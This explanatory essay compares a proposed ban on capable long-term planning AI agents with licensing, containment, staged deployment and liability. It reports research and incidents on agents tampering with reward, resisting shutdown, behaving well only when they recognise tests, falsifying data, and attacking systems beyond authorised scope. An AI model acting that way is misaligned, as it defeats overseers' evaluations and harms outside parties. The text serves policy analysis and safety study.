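# Prohibition versus licensing, liability and testing for long-term planning AI agents

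## Planning agents and the five ways to regulate them

A planning agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by predicting the results of different courses of action and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. A chess program is one example. The dispute over regulation concerns much stronger systems, which could plan over months or years better than people do and act on their plans through the internet, including by spending money and signing contracts. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that the law forbid developers to build such systems above a certain level of capability, because safety tests are unlikely to reveal their dangerous tendencies. The four main alternatives would let developers build them on condition that they obtain a licence, pay for any damage, release the system in stages, or isolate it from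 outside networks.

### How an agent plans

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) adopts the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and affects them through actuators. A piece of software may use an email inbox as its sensor and a payment form as its actuator. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which reacts to the temperature but does not plan.

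To plan, an agent also needs a world model and a way of scoring outcomes. The world model is a component, learned from data, that takes a situation and a proposed action and returns a prediction of what happens next. Feeding each prediction back in with another proposed action gives a forecast for a whole sequence. The score usually takes the form of reward, a number that the agent receives at each step as a signal of how well things are going. Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust a system so that it collects more reward. For a plan of N actions, the quantity to maximise is

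value of the plan = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N]

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second and so on, and E stands for the expected value, an average over the ways the world might respond. Michael Cohen, the lead author of the *Science* article and a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a standard way of taking that average on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works, evaluates an action under each of them, and weights the results by how likely each hypothesis is. (He has also worked on a more cautious rule, which judges an action by its worst result under any hypothesis that is still plausible.) A typical planner then carries out the opening of the highest-scoring plan, observes what happens and plans again.

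### The purchasing agent

The planning period, N, strongly affects which actions look worthwhile. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to train and sell an agent that runs a manufacturer's purchasing for twelve months. The agent has a budget, internet access and authority to sign contracts. It is rewarded for the money it saves over the year and penalized heavily if the production line ever stops for lack of parts.

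Suppose the manufacturer uses 1,000 pumps a month and pays $100 for each. A second supplier would charge $90, but approving it costs $60,000 upfront and takes three months, so the savings of $10,000 a month begin in month four. Over six months, the switch saves $30,000 and costs $60,000. Over nine months it breaks even, and over twelve it gains $30,000. An agent that adds up six months of results will stay with the old supplier and an agent that adds up twelve will switch, even if they have the same world model and face the same prices.

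*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a deliberately short-sighted agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. It never starts a plan that builds new capabilities but takes more than N steps to produce a benefit, which makes it easier for overseers to foresee where its actions might lead. How long an agent runs is therefore separate from how far ahead it plans. Software that handled purchasing for a year but never looked more than a week ahead would not be a long-term planner.

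Approving a supplier is a harmless investment. Getting a higher spending limit, or a spare account with administrator rights, is also an investment, since it takes some effort in March and may be very useful by October. Both can be worth the trouble for an agent that plans a year ahead, but not for one that plans only a week ahead.

### Long-term planning agents

Cohen and colleagues are concerned with what they call long-term planning agents. On the podcast, the host, Jakub Kraus, read out their definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. "Prefer" and "expect" describe a calculation like the one above and don't imply an inner life. Cohen named reinforcement learning agents with long planning periods as the central example in current research.

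The definition of a long-term planning agent does not mention harm. Cohen accepted that some of these agents would be benign, even "magnificent", but said that nobody yet understands which ones those are or how to make them. The proposed ban applies only to long-term planning agents that are also "dangerously capable". In the passage Osogami quotes, that term covers systems trained with enough resources that they might show dangerous capabilities. The capability that matters to Cohen is escape from human control. A small program that schedules deliveries a year ahead would remain legal, even though it would be a long-term planning agent.

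These systems are singled out because they have an incentive to stop people from withholding their reward. Suppose a developer gives an advanced system the objective of maximising its reward, and people can at some point withhold that reward. A plan that takes away their power to withhold it then scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that doesn't. In the purchasing case, a manager who can switch the agent off in June puts its reward for July to December at risk. Cohen and colleagues hold that the same incentive arises for long-term planning agents in general, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them.

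Cohen set out a fuller version of the argument on the podcast, from a paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It assumes that the agent

- forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do;
- acts rationally under uncertainty, which includes gathering information whenever the information is worth its cost;
- cannot rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal would bring high reward;
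- can experiment with that signal without great expense.

Cohen concludes that if some course of action would give a sufficiently advanced agent control of human infrastructure, the agent would probably take it and then keep spending resources to guard its reward against interruption. LawZero, an AI safety organisation, likewise notes in its short biography *Michael Cohen* that this result depends on several assumptions.

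Cohen stated explicitly that the argument does not establish which agents people are likely to build. It depends heavily on the assumption about interfering with the reward signal. He finds that assumption far less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that supplied any experience they asked for. He said science does not understand the brain well enough to explain the difference. If training could give an artificial agent a similar reluctance, the argument would not apply to that agent, but he knows of no reliable way to do this.

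### How far today's agents fit the definition

Developers build most of today's agents around large language models, programs that first learn to imitate human text by predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning follows, and may reward the model for answers that human raters approve of. When asked in September 2024 how to classify these models, Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid" that is technically a reinforcement learner, but a weak one whose strength comes from imitating people.

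The mixture matters because imitation and reinforcement learning have different effects as they improve. A better imitator resembles a person more closely. It may need more than human ability to do so, since predicting exactly what someone would write next can take elaborate calculation, but its text advances a goal only about as well as the person's own text would have. A reinforcement learner collects more reward as it improves, and nothing limits it to the human level. Cohen acknowledged that a developer might retrain an imitator towards some other objective and so bring out abilities that imitation had left unused.

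The balance was already shifting when Osogami wrote in 2025. He pointed to models that developers optimise specifically for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and to language models placed inside a separate controller that breaks a job into subtasks and searches for a good sequence of steps. Some controllers generate several candidates and keep the best. Others use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching sequences through partly random trials and spends more effort on the promising branches. A language model inside such a search is much closer to the planner described above than a chatbot is.

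Longer chains of reasoning do not by themselves turn a model into a planner, according to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026). An agent that chooses whichever step looks best at the moment makes early commitments it cannot undo, and the damage grows over a long task. The paper shows theoretically that such a policy can fall arbitrarily far short of the best plan. Considering more candidate steps does not help if the agent scores them in the same short-sighted way, but looking even one step ahead avoids traps in which every purely step-wise strategy fails. The paper lists three requirements for coherent long-term planning: the agent must explicitly evaluate the future, carry later values back to earlier choices, and limit its commitment. In the pump example, the second requirement means that the savings in month ten have to count in the decision made in month one.

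A typical agent of 2026 therefore only partly fits the definition. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards goals, and some controllers compare plans, but much of its competence comes from imitation, and step-by-step reasoning is a poor substitute for comparing outcomes months away. The purchasing agent would fit better, because its developer trains it on the result of a whole year.

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Citing a press account of METR's latest update, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth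 of Human Work* that by November the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. Results on everyday assignments are lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its own agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight. A human buyer's working year is roughly 2,000 hours, and researchers dispute how well any of these figures apply to such work.

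### Five regimes

A legislature that had to decide what to do about the purchasing agent could choose among five regimes, or combine several of them.

A prohibition, or ban, forbids anyone to build a certain class of system, whatever precautions they offer to take. If the purchasing agent falls within that class, the developer may not train it, even with a promise of close supervision. Cohen and colleagues would add strict controls on the resources needed to build such systems. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers can verify that an advanced planner is safe.

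Under licensing, a developer may not build or release a system until an authority has approved it. The developer of the purchasing agent would apply and submit its evidence, and the authority could refuse or attach conditions, such as a cap on the value of any one contract.

Mandatory containment is a legal duty to keep a system isolated from outside networks and people while the developer trains it, tests it or uses it internally. The purchasing agent could practise on simulated suppliers but could not write to real ones. Since a manufacturer cannot use the agent until it can contact suppliers, a containment rule needs another rule to determine whether and when the agent may leave containment.

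Staged deployment means releasing an agent in steps, with each wider release allowed only after evidence from the previous one. The agent might first draft orders for a human buyer to sign, then place small orders alone, then run a single plant for a month before any customer trusted it with a full year's budget.

Strict liability lets a developer build and sell an agent but makes the developer pay for harm the agent causes, even if the developer was not careless. If the agent broke into a supplier's computers to read its price list, the supplier would not have to show that the developer had skipped a precaution. The rule is also meant to prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

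The regimes differ in when they act and in what somebody has to prove.

| Regime | When it acts | Who must prove what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Before building | The regulator must show that the system belongs to the banned class. Evidence of safety does not help the developer. |
| Licensing | Before building or before release | The developer must satisfy the authority that the system is safe enough. |
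| Mandatory containment | During training, testing and internal use | The developer must show that the isolation holds. |
| Staged deployment | Before each wider release | The developer must show that the previous step went well enough. |
| Strict liability | After harm | The injured party must prove the harm and show that the agent caused it, but need not prove carelessness. |

A containment duty concerns the barriers around the purchasing agent, so a developer could meet it while knowing little about what the agent would do if it got out. Licensing and staged deployment both call for evidence about the agent's behaviour, most of which a developer gets by testing.

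## Why capable planning agents may be impossible to test

Cohen and colleagues argue that testing cannot supply this evidence for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. A test for escape has to offer the agent some way to escape. If the way out is real, the agent may take it, and if it is fake, the agent may notice. The argument has four premises:

1. A capable agent that maximises reward over a long period gains by removing people's power to control it.
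2. A test reveals this tendency only if the agent treats its opportunity as real.
3. A real opportunity is dangerous, because the agent may succeed.
4. A capable agent will recognise a fake opportunity.

If all four hold, a dangerous agent and a harmless one will both pass any test that is safe to run. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to plan for systems that nobody can safely test.

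To find out whether the purchasing agent would stop a manager from switching it off, its developer could leave the password to an administrator account where the agent will come across it. If the account is real, the agent could use it to lock the manager out. A dummy account avoids that risk, but the agent may notice a detail that doesn't fit, such as a server with no activity from other employees. Its best plan is then to leave the account alone, because passing the test lets it go on to a year of purchasing and reward.

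### The incentive to remove human control

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne gave the main argument for the first premise in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter illustrated it in The Decoder with a box that rates how good the world is by displaying a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so from then on the best plans are those that control what the camera sees.

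The purchasing agent would face the same ambiguity. Its reward might depend on the money the manufacturer really saves or on the savings the accounting system records, and the two figures agree until somebody falsifies the records.

False records alone would not keep the reward high for long, because people would notice and shut the agent down. Cohen made this point in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, when a host asked why the agent would not just rewrite its own memory. To keep the reward high over a long period, the agent must also prevent people from undoing its tampering. It also never reaches a point where it has done enough. A plan that raises the chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ scores higher than one that leaves the chance unchanged, however much it harms everyone else. Cohen and Hutter conclude that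 such an agent would compete with people for all usable energy.

Besides the four assumptions already listed, the paper makes two about the agent's chances of success. Cohen went through all six in the interview, and each could be false.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do. | A narrow system may do its task well without ever working out what earns reward. |
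| 2. It acts rationally under uncertainty. | Cohen has designed an agent that deliberately breaks this assumption. |
| 3. It cannot rule out that tampering pays. | For a chess program, "winning earns reward" is much simpler than any hypothesis about a computer that scores the game. |
| 4. Experiments are cheap. | An agent that counts only its next five rewards would lose too many of them. |
| 5. Some course of action would give the agent control, and it can find that course. | The agent has very few actions available. |
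| 6. An advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent wherever winning is possible. | The agent is not much more capable than the people who oppose it. |

The first four assumptions lead to tampering, and the last two make the tampering dangerous. The length of the planning period matters most for the fourth assumption. An experiment that takes an afternoon uses a tenth of a five-day week but only 0.2% of a 250-day working year, so an agent that plans a year ahead loses very little of its time by running it.

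The best reason to doubt the first premise is that trained agents may not pursue reward. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. One of the hosts compared this to breeding from the dog that performs best in each litter. The descendants get better at the task, but none of them learns that a selection process exists. Cohen replied that a capable agent often has to work out its goal as it goes along. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of success, and it can interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without, in effect, trying to.

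His reply is fairly convincing for an agent that has to learn a new market every few months, but less so for today's language-model agents, which owe much of their skill to imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had its new model, GPT-6 Astra, produce the next turn, while another language model imitated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of these turns (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged none as part of a broader harmful plan. In the published examples, the model took reckless shortcuts towards something the user had asked for, such as using a password without permission, which is far from an attempt to gain lasting control.

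Developers might also be able to build agents without this incentive. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes design principles that remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward. This result is compatible with the 2022 paper, which Hutter also co-wrote. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the 2022 paper's assumptions, and thinks that avoiding them would take deliberate effort. A regulator would then need to know which kind of agent a developer had built, and a test might not show this even if the agent passed.

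### How much a passed test proves

An agent does not have to be certain that an opportunity is fake before it leaves it alone. Say the purchasing agent earns one unit of reward a month. If it takes control of its own off switch, it will collect all 12. If it behaves, it can expect 9, because the manager may stop it early. If it tries to use a dummy account, the developer scraps it and it collects nothing. Let p be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that the account is a dummy. Then

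value of using the account = 12 × (1 − p)

value of leaving it alone = 9

Using the account scores higher only when p is below 25%. A moderate suspicion is therefore enough to produce good behaviour.

By the same calculation, the agent would hold back after release for as long as it put the chance of a trap above 25%. That restraint ends once the agent can tell traps from real opportunities, and it may not even need to tell them apart. Osogami points out that an agent could act harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time its developer will have released it, or wait until its supervisors are not paying attention. He adds that people also behave differently in job interviews, as do manufacturers in product tests.

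Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a measure of what the regulator loses. Before any test, the regulator puts the chance that an agent is unsafe at 20%. Safe agents pass the test 95% of the time, and the other 5% are false alarms. Unsafe agents that take the opportunity for real pass only 10% of the time. After a pass,

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

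The test has cut the risk to about an eighth of what it was. Now let unsafe agents recognise the test and pass as often as safe ones do:

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.19 / 0.95 = 20%

The regulator learns nothing from the test, and repeating it doesn't help. The risk stays at 20% even after a hundred passes if the agent can recognize tests, whereas passing a second, independent test would lower the risk from 2.6% to about 0.3% if it couldn't.

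The risk that remains after an agent passes a test rises with how often unsafe agents recognise the test. It is 4.6% if they recognise it one time in ten, and 12% if they recognise it half the time. To estimate this risk, a developer would have to measure how often agents recognise tests and whether unsafe agents behave better when they do.

### Real opportunities and weaker agents

If a developer gave the agent a real opportunity to misbehave, it wouldn't matter whether the agent recognised the test. An accident during a cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026 showed how that can go wrong. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents found each other on an unauthorised message board, and that hundreds of them coordinated an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed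 the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

The incident only partly supports the third premise. An evaluation led to an attack on an outsider, but the agents seem to have been trying only to succeed at a difficult task, and people were able to discover and investigate the attack. If an agent used a real opportunity to take lasting control, people would not have that chance.

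Researchers can try to avoid this danger by studying weaker agents first. They can give an agent a real opportunity to misbehave at little risk if it is too weak to exploit it, and learn which training methods make it try. They can also test a moderately capable agent in a convincing simulation, since it probably won't recognize that the situation is fake.

On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen replied that such a record would not be evidence about agents that do see through it. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years in which the method worked on the most advanced agents of the day, and it would then fail on the first agent that recognised the trick. Cohen called this outcome "totally predictable". Geoffrey Irving, research director at what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, took a milder view in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about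 to break*. He called work on less capable models "helpful but insufficient" for the risks from much more advanced ones.

Cohen's reply is strong against any safety record that depends on the agent not recognizing that it is being tested. It is weaker against research on weak agents that explains why a certain kind of training produces a certain kind of goal, because the explanation may apply to more capable agents even if the pass rate does not. Cohen himself wants the ban to end once there is better theory. He also assumes that the failure comes suddenly, without warning. If models instead get better at recognizing tests gradually, developers can track the change and trust their tests less as it happens.

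Another proposal is to have each generation of agents oversee a slightly stronger one. Cohen rejects this for reinforcement learning agents. A strong enough agent could take control of the reward signal and set everyone's reward to the maximum, including its overseers'. The overseers would not need to conspire with it, because doing nothing would be enough. He does not have this worry about overseers that imitate people.

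### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting the runs in which the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task before it answers, mentions a possible test. OpenAI did this for the simulated coding tasks. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, did it in six settings it designed to bring out deception and sabotage.

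| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, real coding work | Mix of models | 0.76% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

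Within each setting, the newer model mentions tests more often. The large gap between the two settings is probably due partly to how artificial the scenarios are. OpenAI's simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real run out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra mentioned a test far more often than the models in the real traffic had, although OpenAI cautions that the comparison is loose because the real traffic came from several models.

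Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported significantly higher stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the company's findings, notes a rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", so a count of what models write down is likely to be too low. Transformer suggests that the undercount may be larger for Astra because it writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

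These rates make good results hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's settings, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. A model's score can improve because the model has become safer or because it has become better at spotting tests, so the drop from 36% to 0.17% doesn't by itself show that Astra is safer. Apollo concluded that, given the high awareness and the short time it had for testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

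In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer. Stated awareness of testing therefore does not explain the improvement, but Astra might have recognized tests without mentioning them and behaved better as a result.

OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, was not reassured. He said a drop from a high rate to almost zero looked like a patch for one specific behaviour that left the underlying drives in place.

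A separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives his doubt some support. AISI put Astra, which had a perfect score on a similar test from a different organisation, in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked unrelated outside software projects and deceived the people who ran them. All of the targets were simulated. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs.

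AISI's result also complicates the fourth premise. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If the model attacks only when it has worked out that the targets are fake, the runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and had then gone beyond their authorised scope. Believing that it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, can evidently make a model behave worse as well as better.

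The argument that capable planning agents may be impossible to test depends on an agent recognising a test and behaving better because of it. OpenAI tries to measure this separately by looking for runs in which a model's reasoning about graders or monitors seems to lead to the behaviour under evaluation, in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. The company found such runs among those it had graded as well behaved, but it concedes that the method relies on interpreting the chain of thought and cannot establish cause. There is thus good evidence that today's models recognise tests, but weaker evidence that this recognition hides a dangerous goal.

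### Examining a model's internals

Because behaviour can mislead, a developer can also look at the computation that produces it. Interpretability researchers try to identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, such as being in a test. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results, the internal signals pointed to a suspicion of testing in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Of the individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal signals, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were unclear. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases.

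This improves on reading transcripts, but it only identifies which results to distrust. A harmless agent may recognise a test as easily as a dangerous agent does. If every capable agent recognises every test, a regulator who discards the compromised results will have none left.

A more ambitious method is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, then run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. With the internal signals of awareness turned down, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, and other results changed little. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave somewhat worse in realistic conditions than in tests, or that its suspicion of tests might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. The suppression also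 worked better on stated awareness than on unstated awareness, so some recognition probably remained.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of wrongdoing itself. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, Anthropic found internal evidence that the model registered them as transgressions at the time. In those cases the wrongdoing was already visible in the model's behaviour, but a regulator would need the method to work on an agent whose behaviour showed nothing wrong.

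In the earlier example, an agent that passes a test which unsafe agents always recognise still has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If an internal examination clears 95% of safe agents and catches 90% of unsafe ones, passing it lowers that risk to 2.6%, the same as passing a behavioural test that no agent recognises. If it catches only half of the unsafe agents, the risk is about 12%. To measure the detection rate, researchers would need to try the examination on agents they knew to be unsafe. They can deliberately train weak models to misbehave, but Cohen's objection applies again, because a method that catches weak agents may miss strong ones, and calibrating it on strong agents would mean building the dangerous system first.

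## How a ban would work

A regulator can find out how a developer built a planning agent even if no test can show whether the agent is safe. The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose therefore depends on an agent's design and the resources used to build it, not on its behaviour. A developer could break such a law by building an agent that would never have harmed anyone.

### From definition to prohibition

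The core of the law, as Cohen described it on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, would be a legal definition of a long-term planning agent and a ban on developing one above a certain level of capability. Nobody can measure the capability of an agent that does not exist yet, so regulators need a proxy they can check in advance. Cohen would start with a list of dangerous capabilities that indicate an agent could escape human control and take over infrastructure. Experts would then estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce an agent with those capabilities.

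The resource he mentioned is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. He called this measure rough and crude. According to Osogami, it is the only specific criterion the *Science* article suggests, and the article gives no figure for it.

Suppose experts' best guess is that an agent needs 10²⁸ FLOP of training before it could escape, but they can't rule out 10²⁶. Cohen would set the limit at the lowest amount they can't rule out, 10²⁶. This would ban planning agents trained with between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP, even though the experts think those agents are probably harmless.

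A ban on building also has to stop developers before they finish, because by then the dangerous agent exists. Cohen and colleagues therefore add mandatory reporting and controls on production. For instance, a legislature could require data centres to report large training runs in advance and allow chip makers to sell only to registered buyers. For development abroad, Cohen suggested treaties or restrictions on access to hardware. He also said the whole idea might need more careful academic study before any legislature acted on it.

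Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however good they become at it, because he does not expect them to pursue goals much more effectively than the people they copy. A regulator could check whether a system qualifies from its training records, without testing it. Most commercial chatbots would not qualify, because they usually get some reinforcement learning as well. They would need to be legal on other grounds, such as a short planning period or training compute below the threshold.

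The ban would have no fixed end date. Cohen would relax it, or change it to allow particular kinds of agent, once researchers could verify that an advanced planner would not escape if given the chance. By his argument, passing tests is not enough, so the assurance would have to come from better theory. In 2024 he thought researchers had no real roadmap for producing that assurance.

### What has changed since 2024

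Cohen considered the language models of 2024 weak reinforcement learners, and he was very unsure how far they were from the line. On the podcast he first put the safe level of training compute at 10 to the "20 something" FLOP, then said it might be 10 to the "30 something", depending on the next few years. Osogami estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A line at 10²⁵ would have excluded a planner trained with that much compute, while a line at 10³⁰ would have allowed a training run 25,000 times larger.

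Developers have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and their agents have broken into real computers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several cases from 2026 besides the attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI models in that attack also accessed four other public services. Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments run by outside companies and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up gave it internet access.

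None of these agents took lasting control of anything, so the incidents do not show that current systems are dangerously capable in Cohen's sense. But to escape, an agent would need to break into computers, which some agents can now do. A regulator drawing up the list of dangerous capabilities today would have to decide whether this skill alone makes a system dangerously capable, a question that was mostly hypothetical in 2024.

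### Three other designs

Several proposals would ban a class of system other than long-term planning agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) objects to how much control people hand over to an agent, however far ahead it plans. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit AI vastly more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

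| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would lift the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning agents trained with enough resources that they might escape human control | A way to verify that an advanced agent is safe |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits | No condition given; people should always keep some control |
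| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues | New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Possible conditions: years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project |

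Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. The ban applies only to the fifth level, because at the lower levels the developer still controls what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block messages to outsiders.

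This line poorly matches the danger Cohen worries about. A coding assistant that writes and runs a short script may be banned, depending on how a court reads "predefined constraints". A superhuman planner with a fixed set of tools would stay legal, even if those tools let it send email, sign contracts and pay people, which it could use to hire someone to write the code. Mitchell and colleagues also found no clear benefit in full autonomy, a conclusion that is harder to defend now that companies such as OpenAI use coding agents in their daily work.

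The Statement on Superintelligence attracted a much wider group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), its first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 70,000 people have signed it. Its second condition is public support, so a system that every expert trusted would remain illegal if the public did not want it. The statement leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met.

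Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to implement such a prohibition. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, including some that exceed the limit. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developer could not legally repeat that run.

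They would also restrict research, despite conceding that this is normally a bad idea, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 10²² after a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and its developer would no longer need approval. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

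The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues applies whether or not a system plans. A huge model trained only to imitate people would be exempt under Cohen's rule but illegal under the treaty. Regulators would not have to decide what counts as a planner, but the treaty would ban many more harmless systems than Cohen's rule. It does exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars.

### Bans before legislatures

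As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted any of these bans. The most detailed attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. A UK bill has a similar aim (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

Sanders and Casar's summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published before they introduced the bill, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also included any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version is narrower on the first point, requiring that the system surpass people across most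 fields.

The bill also has a list similar to Cohen's list of dangerous capabilities. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Chinese-language report, names four of the warning signs that would make a system illegal: evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes itself more capable.

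The prohibition on superintelligence would be permanent. For other systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the bill would pause development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy these systems, so the bill combines a ban with licensing. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that did so.

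The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, called for action on the first day of the new session. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Even if it passed, President Trump could veto it, and his administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing before release.

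Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. This is a serious drafting problem, because Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to AI systems that had escaped controls and accessed outside computers without permission, and unauthorised cyberattacks are on the list of warning signs. The sponsors might answer that the new department could supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, so a company may not have to destroy the model, but the bill would still cover existing AI.

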